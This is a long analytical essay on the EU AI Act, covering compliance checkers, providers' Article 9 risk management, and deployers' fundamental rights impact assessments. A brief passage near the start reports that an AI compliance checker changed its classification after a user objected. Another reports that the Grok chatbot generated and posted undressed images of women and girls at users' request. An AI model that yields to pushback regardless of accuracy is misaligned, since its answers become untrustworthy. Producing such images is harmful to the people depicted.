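Small companies often take these questions to a free online compliance checker. The most visited had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, collected 45 checkers and selected 12 for study. They wrote fact sheets for six cases: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. They answered the questionnaires of eight checkers for each case, which produced 48 reports.

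All eight checkers gave a risk level, but only four established whether the user was a provider or a deployer, and only two whether the product was an AI system or a model. Users can't tell which duties apply without knowing their role. All eight covered the bans and the high-risk class, but only one covered Article 9, which sets out the risk management required for high-risk systems.

The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may", with averages of 34% for the TÜV Risk Navigator and 83% for the Commission's own checker. Some of this hedging is appropriate, because the law depends on facts the tool does not have. But the reports often did not identify which missing fact would decide the classification. Of 220 sentences containing words like "must" or "should", 168 (76%) gave the user no specific instruction. That share falls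 to 15% if stating a legal duty counts as guidance, which seems fair for tools offered mainly for classification.

Tao and colleagues did not establish the correct legal answer for every output, so the study gives no overall error rate. Most of the misclassifications they describe involve the distinction between banned and high-risk systems, where a checker leaves out a condition of the ban. The TÜV tool, for instance, treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban applies to its use for law enforcement in public spaces. A user with a lawful private system had to give a false answer to continue.

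A chatbot-based checker classified the same system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk, the correct answer, when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The new answer was better, but a user could object to a correct answer in the same way. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's description was complete or consistent. The draft guidelines contain enough worked examples to improve the tools' questions, but they can't stop a user from describing the system wrongly.

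### Are fixed lists risk-based?

Ebers argues that the Act is not fully risk-based, because important parts of it don't tie duties to the risk of the concrete application. He also objects that the Act leaves out benefits and relies on closed categories, which the legislature set in advance with little empirical evidence. He would prefer case-by-case assessment. Closed categories can impose too many duties on some systems and too few on others. For example, an exam scorer carries the full set of duties even if it almost never wrongly fails a pupil, while a spam filter carries none even if it loses offer letters.

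Ebers thinks the Act contains the tools to correct this as authorities apply it. But so far the Commission has instead made the exemption test more mechanical than the words "significant risk of harm" required, by ruling out a separate assessment of risk.

The first argument for lists is legal certainty. A company can find out its obligations before it spends money on development, and the answer should be the same in every member state. This certainty is incomplete, since the Commission's draft takes nearly 150 pages to explain Annex III alone. Even so, it is easier to determine whether a program evaluates learning outcomes than whether its risk exceeds some threshold.

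A list also leaves less room for self-serving judgement. If classification depended on each system's estimated risk, providers could use risk hacking to avoid the high-risk duties altogether, not just to lower their residual risk ratings. Case-by-case classification is also partly circular, because the exam-scoring company can't know that its program is low-risk until it has done the kind of assessment required of high-risk systems. The Article 6(3) exemption still lets providers judge some matters themselves, but they judge what the system does, which an outsider can check more easily than a probability.

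The Act has the Commission reassess risk by type of use. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It must consider, among other things, what harm has already occurred, whether people can opt out, how reversible the outcome is and how large the benefits are. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. It must review Annex III every year. These provisions partly address Ebers's complaints about evidence and benefits.

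The Commission can add high-risk uses only within the eight existing areas. A chatbot sold as a companion for lonely people, with no biometric functions, fits none of them. If such chatbots turned out to cause serious harm, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add an area. Amending it through the Omnibus took them about eight months, even with a deadline approaching.

Ebers is right that a system's class is a poor guide to the risk of that particular system. This is tolerable for listed systems, because the class only determines who has to assess the risk properly. It is more serious for unlisted systems such as the spam filter, whose provider has no duty under the Act to find out how many offer letters it filters out.

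## The provider's duty to manage risk and how far ahead it must look

The provider of a high-risk system must find out what harm the system could do, reduce that harm, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Omnibus postponed this duty but did not change its wording, which the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives in full. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the postponement lengthens the time before important safeguards apply. The duty may also become narrower for AI in regulated products, because the European Union has told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where equivalent sector rules can replace parts of Article 9.

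Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, closely analyses the 2021 draft of the article. The final text keeps most of the draft article, but some of the differences matter.

### The steps of Article 9

Article 9 requires providers to manage risk continuously throughout an AI system's life. Schuett concludes that a provider needs at least two rounds of risk management, one during development and one before the system goes on sale. The article's final wording still supports that conclusion, and also requires planning and regular review.

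In each round, the provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use it as intended. The exam-scoring company might list the risks that pupils writing in their second language get lower marks and that essays in which pupils describe their families are leaked. Article 9 does not specify how to find these risks. Schuett mentions risk taxonomies, incident databases and scenario analysis, and a structured "what if" session is another option.

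The company then estimates and evaluates the risks under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a school might use the scores to sort pupils into ability groups, although the company sells the program only for marking exams. The company must also act on the risks of misuse, because Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2. Article 9(2)(d) alone would not require this, since it covers only the risks identified under Article 9(2)(a), which mentions only intended use.

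After the sale, the provider must also evaluate risks that show up in its monitoring data. Schuett points out that this duty covers misuse nobody could have foreseen, once the provider has evidence of it. The Omnibus dropped the plan for a binding monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties start.

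Article 9(5) puts the measures against risk in order:

1. Design and development, as far as technically feasible. The company could train the program on more papers by second-language pupils.
2. Control measures, where appropriate, for risks that design cannot eliminate. The program could pass uncertain papers to a teacher.
3. Information for deployers and, where appropriate, training. The company could tell schools how often the program is wrong about second-language pupils, and show teachers how to check.

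Without this order of measures, providers would be tempted to start with a warning, which is the cheapest measure and usually the weakest. The provider must also consider what knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have. For example, a confidence interval in an appendix won't help a teacher who has to return 120 papers by Friday.

The risk left after these measures must be acceptable for each hazard (a potential source of harm) and for the system overall. The overall risk can be unacceptable even if the risk from each hazard is acceptable. If a system has 20 independent hazards and each has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Schuett says a provider that cannot reach an acceptable level must stop development and deployment. Such a provider does not meet the requirements of Article 9 and so cannot lawfully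 sell the system, although the article contains no instruction to stop.

Testing helps the provider choose measures and shows whether the system performs consistently. The provider must test the system before selling it, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The exam-scoring company might require 95% confidence that its system wrongly fails no more than 1 in 1,000 papers by second-language pupils. Showing this would take about 3,000 such papers with no wrong fails. The company can't switch to the average for all pupils after seeing the results.

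Finally, the provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Nearly everyone whose papers the program scores is under 18, so this concern applies to the program's ordinary use.

The main changes since the draft that Schuett analysed are these:

| Subject | 2021 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | "Known and foreseeable" | Known and "reasonably foreseeable" |
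| Reduction by design | "As far as possible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Test metrics | "Preliminarily defined", which Schuett linked to the lack of settled practice | "Prior defined" |
| Remaining risk | Provider must communicate it to users | No separate sentence; Article 9 refers to the information duties in Article 13 |
| Groups needing attention | Children | People under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups |

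Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, turn Article 9 into a checklist that begins, sensibly, with a description of the system. One entry could mislead because it calls for identifying risks "affecting the AI system", whereas Article 9 concerns risks that the system poses to people. For example, a server failure the night before results day affects the system, but it belongs in this assessment only because of its effect on pupils.

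### Risks that design or information can reduce

Article 9(3) limits the provider's risk management duty to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. The 2021 draft had no such limit. The Council proposed it, and Schuett warned that it would narrow providers' responsibility. The limit became law with a slight change, so that it covers the risks referred to in the whole article, not only those in paragraph 2.

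Some exclusions from Article 9 are easy to accept. If schools dismiss their examiners because the program is cheaper, no redesign will give the examiners their jobs back. But Article 9 still covers the risk that a school will use the scores for ability grouping, because the company can reduce it. The company can't supervise the school, but it can explain that scores from one exam predict later performance poorly, or supply only pass and fail results.

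The limit causes trouble if a provider applies it too early, because the provider must identify a risk before it can tell whether design would reduce it. Taken literally, the limit would also exclude from Article 9 a grave risk that no design change could reduce, so the provider would never have to judge whether that risk was acceptable, while a milder and more tractable risk would stay in. The best answer is that leaving out a function is also a design decision. If the program cannot mark poetry fairly, the company can eliminate that risk by not letting it mark poetry.

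A careful provider would list every risk it finds, noting which ones it excludes under Article 9(3) and why. Schools could use that list, since the risks a provider cannot reduce are often the ones a deployer must address in its own assessment.

### Known, reasonably foreseeable and unforeseeable harms

Under Article 3(13), reasonably foreseeable misuse is any use that departs from the system's intended purpose but that could come about through "reasonably foreseeable" conduct by people or through contact with other systems, whether or not those use AI. The definition makes clear what misuse is, but it repeats the words "reasonably foreseeable" without explaining them. The Act does not define a "known" risk either.

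Schuett calls a risk known if the harm has already occurred or is certain to occur. The provider is held to what it could know with reasonable effort, because it could otherwise escape the duty by not looking. An entry in an incident database or a public report that received significant media attention is enough to make a risk known. A risk is foreseeable if the harm has not yet occurred but someone can already identify it.

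For the exam-scoring company, worse results for second-language writers are a known risk. A foreseeable risk is that pupils will use an AI writing assistant to tailor their coursework to the scorer, raising their marks without improving their writing. This risk comes from the interaction between two AI systems, each of which may be working as intended.

A harm that was unforeseeable can become foreseeable. In 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox scanners replaced digits in documents with other legible digits, because the compression software reused patches of the image that looked alike. A company scoring scanned maths papers in 2012 could have foreseen smudges and missing pages, but it could hardly have foreseen a clean 8 where the pupil had written a 6, a risk that has been known since 2013.

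Whether a harm is foreseeable also depends on how specifically one describes it. In 2012, a provider could have foreseen that a scan might differ from the paper, but not that digits would be swapped. The description only needs to be specific enough for the provider to choose a measure. Comparing a sample of scans with the original papers would have caught the swapped digits even if nobody had predicted them. "The system may be biased" is always foreseeable because it is so general, but it doesn't help a provider decide what to do.

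### Whose foresight counts

The Act does not say who must be able to foresee the risk, but the word "reasonably" suggests a competent provider of that kind of system. This reading also fits Schuett's account of known risks, though no court has confirmed it. If the test were what the provider's actual team could foresee, a company making software for schools could lighten its duties by hiring people who had never worked in one. A test based on what the general public could foresee would require providers to investigate every popular fear about AI, yet let them ignore technical faults that only specialists understand.

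What the provider's actual team and the public know still matters. If the provider's own tests reveal a fault that no competitor would have suspected, the risk is known to that provider. Pupils can often predict better than any engineer how other pupils will cheat, so a competent provider would ask some of them.

Schuett sees a conflict between legal certainty and protection in deciding how hard a provider must look for risks. Providers need to know when they may stop looking, but they should not cause serious harm and then claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Schuett's rule of thumb is that effort should grow with the potential impact, so that a provider would find it extremely difficult to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. The final text of the Act does not state this rule, though the word "reasonably" is compatible with it.

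A provider can apply the rule without knowing how bad an undiscovered harm would be, because it usually knows the worst that a system of its type could do. An emergency-call sorter can contribute to a death, which a parents'-evening scheduler almost certainly can't, so the sorter justifies a longer search even before anyone has found a fault in it.

### Judging foresight after the harm

An authority or court will usually judge a provider's foresight after something has gone wrong. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of this bias on legal judgments in 1995. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others learned that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed,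 and a majority of them judged the city negligent. Instructing people to guard against hindsight made no real difference.

Someone reviewing the exam-scoring company's work should establish when the decision was made, collect only the evidence a competent provider could have found by then, and ask which risks it supports. Article 9(1) requires providers to document their risk management. A dated record of the risks a team considered and rejected protects an honest provider better than good intentions do, because it shows that the team looked for risks and what it knew at the time. The same record will hurt a provider that wrote down a serious risk and then ignored it.

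### Image generators that undress people

Some harms can be foreseen before a system is released. In June 2019 an app named DeepNude, which turned photographs of clothed women into realistic nudes, went on sale. Its makers withdrew it within days, saying that with 500,000 users the probability of misuse would be too high. Copies and successors followed. In May 2024 the EU adopted a directive on violence against women that requires member states to criminalise publishing fabricated, sexually explicit images of a person without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm.

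Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and girls in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Many of the pictures showed people in bikinis or transparent clothing rather than naked. X restricted the function in January after governments in several countries protested.

Article 9 would not have prevented this even if it had already applied, because generating images is not a listed high-risk use. But a provider that had voluntarily and diligently followed Article 9 in autumn 2025, before adding an image editor to a social network, would have recorded the risk that users would upload photographs of celebrities or people they knew and ask the editor to remove the clothes. It would have classed this risk as known, citing DeepNude and the directive.

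The people at risk are those in the photographs, who may never have used the system. The provider might have estimated that one user in 10,000 would try this in a year, or about 100 people out of a million users. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, at least one attempt would still be almost certain.

On severity, the European Union later referred in the Omnibus to victims' dignity, autonomy and private life and to lasting psychological harm. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a brief for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, notes that such images overwhelmingly affect women and have a "silencing effect" that limits democratic participation. An assessor could have listed all of this in 2025. The silencing effect is the easiest to overlook, because it reaches women who have never appeared in such an image but stop posting for fear of appearing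 in one.

The order of measures in Article 9(5) matters a great deal for deliberate misuse. Instructions and training help a teacher who misunderstands a score, but someone who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate already knows it is wrong. The provider would have had to rely on design, such as removing sexual images from the training data and training the model to refuse, and on controls, such as filters on requests and finished images. It would then have hired people to try to get past these safeguards.

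A diligent team might still have missed how fast the practice would spread when other users could see every successful request. It would then have underestimated the scale, but the case for safeguards did not depend on that estimate.

Lawmakers acted late too. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 contained no ban on such systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council introduced one in its March 2026 negotiating position, and Parliament added an equivalent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS states in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

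The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce such material. It also may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces the material without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must take account of foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards and must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so an accidental output is not a breach.

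Providers of ordinary image generators therefore now have to consider foreseeable misuse, even though their systems are not classed as high-risk and Article 9 does not apply to them. But the new duty covers less than a good risk assessment would. The recitals exclude partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so many of the bikini pictures from X would fall outside the ban. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted careful drafting to protect legitimate uses, which is a fair reason for a narrow prohibition. An assessor has no such reason to ignore pictures outside the ban, since a fabricated bikini picture can also humiliate a schoolgirl.

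### What "acceptable" leaves undecided

Article 9(5) requires measures such that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgement. In practice the provider does, and an authority may later disagree.

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) interprets the standard through ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from safety regulation that divides risks into three zones. It rules out intolerable risks whatever the benefit, while broadly acceptable risks need little attention. Risks in between are tolerable only if the operator reduces them until the burden of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Teichmann places prohibited practices in the intolerable zone and high-risk systems in the middle one.

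This is a useful way to think about the Act, but it doesn't fit the text exactly. Suppose the exam-scoring company could halve its wrong fails among second-language pupils by spending €300,000 on more training papers. Under ALARP, it may refuse if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm avoided. But Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible", and buying papers is clearly feasible. Teichmann can point to "an appropriate balance" in implementing measures in Article 9(4), and to "reasonably" in Article 9(3). Cost therefore probably matters, but a provider that rejects an effective design change purely because of its price is taking a legal risk.

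The undressing ban does not fit neatly into the zones either. Safeguards may make an otherwise unlawful image generator lawful, so the ban partly works like a rule for the middle zone.

According to Schuett, whether a risk is acceptable depends on weighing it against the benefits, within limits set by the Act's protective purpose, so a provider cannot simply apply its own appetite for risk. The final version of Article 9 does not mention benefits, and if they do count, it is unclear whose benefits should be considered. For example, faster marking benefits schools and the company, but the harm falls on a pupil who is wrongly failed.

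Article 9 also does not say which comparison should decide whether a program's risk is acceptable. Suppose teachers would wrongly fail 20 pupils in 50,000 and the program wrongly fails five. The program looks clearly acceptable on the overall totals. But if the teachers' mistakes are spread evenly across all pupils and the program's all fall on the 500 second-language pupils, the program is worse for that group. It wrongly fails five of them, while teachers would wrongly fail about 0.2 on average.

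Teichmann finds no numerical threshold in the Act for how much bias or intrusion into privacy is acceptable. He expects standards bodies and regulators to work out metrics and acceptable levels over time.

### What the draft standard adds

The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, does not set those levels either. According to the iTeh Standards catalogue, its scope leaves each provider to choose its own.

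That is defensible, since no single threshold could suit both a system that scores exams and one that sorts emergency calls. But a provider that follows the standard may one day gain a presumption of conformity for a threshold it chose itself. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft was complete in December 2025 and went to the Commission, with a revised scope, before the public enquiry.

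The draft is more useful on the process. It has separate clauses on criteria for individual risks and for the overall remaining risk, staff competence, foreseeable misuse, and collecting information after the sale. It also requires a risk management file, which would give a later reviewer dated evidence to help guard against hindsight bias.

Its definitions settle several points that the Act leaves open. Foreseeable misuse can be intentional, so a provider cannot plan only for honest mistakes. Harm includes interference with a person's fundamental rights even if they suffer no loss and never find out, so a fabricated nude counts as harm even if its subject never sees it. Vulnerability can be temporary, as after a job loss or during migration, so a pupil who has just arrived in the country might qualify as vulnerable.

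The draft is least convincing where it defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", a phrase that comes from general product safety. People broadly agree that a toaster should not electrocute anyone, but they disagree about how much privacy to give up for safer streets, so a provider could easily mistake its own values, or its customers', for society's.

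The draft offers two partial remedies. It describes consulting affected people as useful for setting the criteria, and lists organisations that can represent them, such as advocacy groups and ombudspersons. It also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, where the law permits some interference. For an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured, no level of violation is acceptable, so a provider has no threshold to set. Most rights that an exam scorer affects are qualified, so its provider still has to choose one. If the provider writes "at most 1 wrong fail in 1,000 papers by second-language pupils" before testing, an auditor can check the result and pupils' representatives can dispute the number, which they could hardly do if the provider wrote only "low".

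## The deployer's assessment of effects on fundamental rights

The exam-scoring company can measure how often its program wrongly fails pupils who write in their second language, but it can't know how many of those pupils a particular school has or whether that school hears appeals before university places are filled. Article 27 of the Act therefore requires some deployers to carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system.

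The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, describes Parliament's part in adding this duty and traces it to human rights impact assessments and to the data protection assessments that EU privacy law already required.

### Who must assess, and from when

The current text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, applies the duty to public bodies, such as a state school or a city council, and to private organisations that provide public services. Recital 96 links such services to areas like education, healthcare and housing, so a private school probably counts. Both kinds of deployer must assess every Annex III system they use, except those for critical infrastructure such as the water supply.

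The duty also covers any deployer, public or private, that uses a listed system to evaluate people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Other private deployers do not have to carry out a FRIA. No deployer has to do one for a system that is high-risk only as part of a regulated product, so a public hospital can introduce an AI-guided scanner without a FRIA.

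The duty starts on 2 December 2027, because Article 27 belongs to Section 3 of Chapter III, which the European Union postponed along with the provider's duties. Some online guides wrongly give the date as 2 August 2026, including Compliance Kit's *FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* and Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment guide*. Compliance Kit adds that the Omnibus did not affect the date, and Agent Liability EU allows no exemption for existing deployments.

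The exemption for older systems in Article 111 covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. A bank can start using a credit-scoring system in 2029 without having to complete a FRIA, provided the design was on the market before December 2027 and has not changed significantly. A state school with an exam-scoring system of the same age has until 2 August 2030. This deadline fits awkwardly with Article 27, which applies to the "first use", because the school may have been using its system for years. The sensible reading is that the school must complete an assessment by then.

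### The six required contents

Agent Liability EU counts seven required contents, but Article 27(1) lists six:

- (a) the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose
- (b) the period and frequency of use
- (c) the kinds of people and groups that this particular use is likely to affect
- (d) the particular harms that are likely to reach them, given what the provider has disclosed
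- (e) how the deployer will implement human oversight, following the instructions for use
- (f) the measures it will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms

The school should list second-language pupils as a separate group under (c) and explain under (f) how a pupil can get a paper re-marked and by when.

Article 27 does not require the deployer to reduce the risks it finds or to judge whether they are acceptable. Of the measures listed, only the oversight in (e) could prevent harm, since those in (f) apply after it has happened. A school could record that the program will probably mark down second-language pupils, describe its complaints form, notify the authority and start scoring papers. Article 27 would not stop it, though discrimination law might. A deployer could also use the word "likely" in (d) to leave out a grave but improbable harm.

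### Notification, reuse and the template

The deployer must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and submit the completed template, but it does not need the authority's approval. Deployers may be exempt from reporting when an authority has allowed a system onto the market early under Article 46(1) for exceptional reasons such as public security. Public authorities must also register their use of the system in the EU database with a summary of the findings, but entries for policing and migration are not public.

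Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the full documents if their work requires it. The Omnibus now routes their requests under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. These bodies can still ask the deployer directly where other laws give them that power.

In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's impact assessment. The Act does not define "similar". Two schools may use the same program in the same way, but if 1% of pupils at the first and 40% at the second are second-language pupils, the second school can copy little more than the description of the process from the first school's FRIA. Deployers should treat a provider's assessment with particular care, because the provider wants to sell the system. A deployer must update its assessment when it "considers"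 that one of the six elements has changed, so the organisation that would have to do the update is also the first to judge whether one is needed.

The template is still a draft. The AI Office published it on 16 November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It also invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. The questions follow the order of Article 27(1), and a draft explanatory notice covers matters such as who must carry out an assessment and when. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an automated online tool. The consultation partly meets a request from ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, for public involvement in the template and guidance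 on carrying out the assessment.

### How it differs from the provider's risk management

| | Provider, under Article 9 | Deployer, under Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Moment | Throughout the system's life, starting in development | Before first use, with updates when something changes |
| Information | Design, test results, reports from many customers | The provider's instructions, and knowledge of its own staff, procedures and the people affected |
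| Question | Is the remaining risk of this system acceptable? | What could our use of it do to these people, and how will we respond? |
| Strongest measure | Redesigning the system | Deciding not to use it |

Neither assessment can replace the other. Suppose the wrong fails in the earlier example, five a year among 50,000 papers, all fall on second-language pupils, and one school scores 1,000 papers a year, ten of them by such pupils. If 1 in 100 of these pupils' papers is wrongly failed, the school should expect a wrong fail about once in ten years. Its staff could use the program for decades without noticing a pattern that is obvious in the provider's data. But the provider can't see that this school releases its results on the last day for accepting university places, so a successful appeal comes too late. The school needs the provider's error rate for second-language pupils to complete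 point (d), and it should ask for that rate if the instructions give only an average.

### Overlap with data protection

Many deployers are already familiar with a similar assessment. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation, whether public or private, must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards.

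Unlike a DPIA, which starts from the handling of data, a FRIA starts from the people a system affects. Suppose a neighbour calls about a woman who has collapsed, and the emergency-call sorter gives the call a low priority. The woman could die even if the system processed the neighbour's voice lawfully and securely, and it may have processed hardly any data about her. A broad DPIA could cover her, since the GDPR refers to the rights of people in general, but a team that works through a list of data flows could easily miss her.

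The 2024 text of Article 27(4) required the FRIA to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the article's obligations. Since the Omnibus, the deployer may refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. EDRi welcomed that the FRIA had survived pressure to weaken or remove it, but warned that cross-referencing could become a shortcut that narrows the FRIA to data protection risks.

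The wording gives some protection against this, because a deployer may cross-refer only where the DPIA "already" meets an obligation. If the DPIA did not cover access to a remedy, a reference to it adds nothing on that point, but someone has to read both documents to notice the gap. Using one document for both assessments is practical. For example, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, describes the AI system once, in a section that serves both assessments, and then has separate questions on whether each is necessary.

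### Rating each right separately

Article 27 does not explain how to rate the risks it asks for. Mantelero calls the missing method the "elephant in the room" and proposes a model. The assessor first describes the system and its setting and identifies the rights at stake, then rates the risk to each right, and finally chooses measures and rates it again. The ratings use four variables, each with four levels from low to very high:

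| Variable | Question | Low | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is the harm? | Improbable | Highly likely |
| Exposure | How much of the identified group could it reach? | Very few people | Almost everyone |
| Gravity | How badly would it impair the right? | Slightly | Seriously, perhaps irreversibly |
| Effort | How hard would it be to overcome and reverse? | Easy | Possibly impossible |

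The assessor uses one matrix to combine probability and exposure into likelihood, and another to combine gravity and effort into severity. A further matrix combines likelihood and severity into a level of risk for that right.

Exposure depends heavily on how the assessor defines the group. Only 1% of the school's pupils write in their second language, so exposure is low if the group is all pupils, but nearly all pupils are exposed if the group is second-language pupils. Both answers are accurate, though Article 27(1)(c) supports the second because it requires the deployer to identify the particular groups that the use is likely to affect.

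The school can also use the variables to choose measures. Having a teacher re-mark every failed paper by a second-language pupil lowers the probability of a wrong fail, and hearing appeals within a week makes a wrong fail easier to reverse. A general apology in the school newsletter changes none of the four ratings, so the school has good reason to leave it out of the plan.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the approach for researchers with EU funding, but it is not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method gives no numeric scores and does not average across rights. Averaging would hide the most serious risks. If the levels were numbered from 1 to 4, a system with a very high risk to one right and a low risk to nine others would average 1.3, close to the bottom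 of the scale. Without numbers, an assessor can't average the levels, but the designers of the matrix still decide how they combine, as with any ordinal scale.

*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free desktop program from Catalonia's data protection authority that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. The program can keep the ratings consistent, but the school still has to think of the late appeal before rating it.

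### Assessing before the decision

The Danish Institute for Human Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) focus more on how the process around the ratings is organised. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) has five phases and a questionnaire, and is written mainly for public authorities. It treats the FRIA as a structured discussion of adverse impacts. Its main requirement is that the assessment inform the decision to deploy a system rather than justify that decision afterwards.

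This is stricter than Article 27, which requires the assessment only by first use. By then a school may have signed a three-year contract, trained its teachers and let its examiners go, so finding the program unsuitable would be expensive and embarrassing. A school that follows the guide would begin while it can still choose another product or none. It would make the purchase conditional on the company providing error rates by group, and talk to second-language pupils and their parents before fixing the appeals procedure. It would also decide who has the authority to stop the project, because a teacher who finds a serious risk can do little if only the head can cancel the contract.

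Mantelero's model and the guide work well together. The model's ratings let deployers compare risks and measures, and following the guide ensures that someone with power over the purchase sees the comparison in time to act on it.

### What organisations examine now

*Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), examines how people in the field handle these questions. FRA published it on 4 December 2025, although some later accounts date it to January 2026. The study draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. It covers asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

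*Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) reports that many of the people interviewed did not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. Organisations had some structured methods for data protection and non-discrimination, but many had none for other rights. They gave little thought to the presumption of innocence, access to remedies or a fair trial. To reduce risks they often relied on human oversight, which fails if the person overseeing the system trusts it too much or can't spot its errors.

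Thirty-eight interviews can't establish how common these gaps are across the EU. As van der Have (2025) notes in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the researchers did their fieldwork in 2024, around the time of the Act's adoption and before anyone had to carry out a FRIA. The study is better evidence of where organisations are starting from. It makes EDRi's worry about cross-references more plausible, since the assessment that deployers may copy from covers the area they already know best. The neglected rights matter in ordinary cases too. For example, a school that checks its scoring system for bias and secures its data may never ask whether a pupil can effectively challenge a mark.

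### One hiring tool, two employers

Suppose a city council and a supermarket chain buy the same program for ranking job applicants. Annex III lists hiring, so the program is high-risk for both, and its provider has the same duties in both cases. But only the city must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), even if the chain rejects 100,000 applicants a year and the city rejects 2,000.

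One reason for this line is that the state has powers that private businesses lack. People cannot choose a different tax office or police force, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is addressed mainly to public institutions. Another reason is cost. Parliament's 2023 text would have required nearly all deployers of Annex III systems to carry out the assessment, including a small company using a CV sorter to hire two people.

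These reasons are weaker for hiring than for policing, because the city hires much as any employer does. The supermarket's applicants can apply elsewhere, but if other chains use the same program, it may reject them for the same reason each time. The Act already treats some private decisions as this important, since it covers private banks and insurers. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from a Spanish consumer organisation, criticises the limited scope and the minimal procedural safeguards.

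The supermarket still has obligations. It will normally need a DPIA, because it uses personal data to evaluate applicants systematically. Discrimination law applies to it, and Article 26 of the Act requires it to assign competent human oversight and tell applicants that it uses the system. In hiring, existing law therefore already covers the two rights that organisations know best, data protection and non-discrimination. But the supermarket does not have to make the wider assessment of other rights or notify an authority. Member states can close part of this gap for workers, because Article 2(11), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, lets them keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better.

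*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so a public body such as a city may assess more thoroughly than it requires or refuse to use AI at all. The paper also argues that a provider could not challenge either choice under EU internal market or fundamental rights law, though the courts have not settled this.

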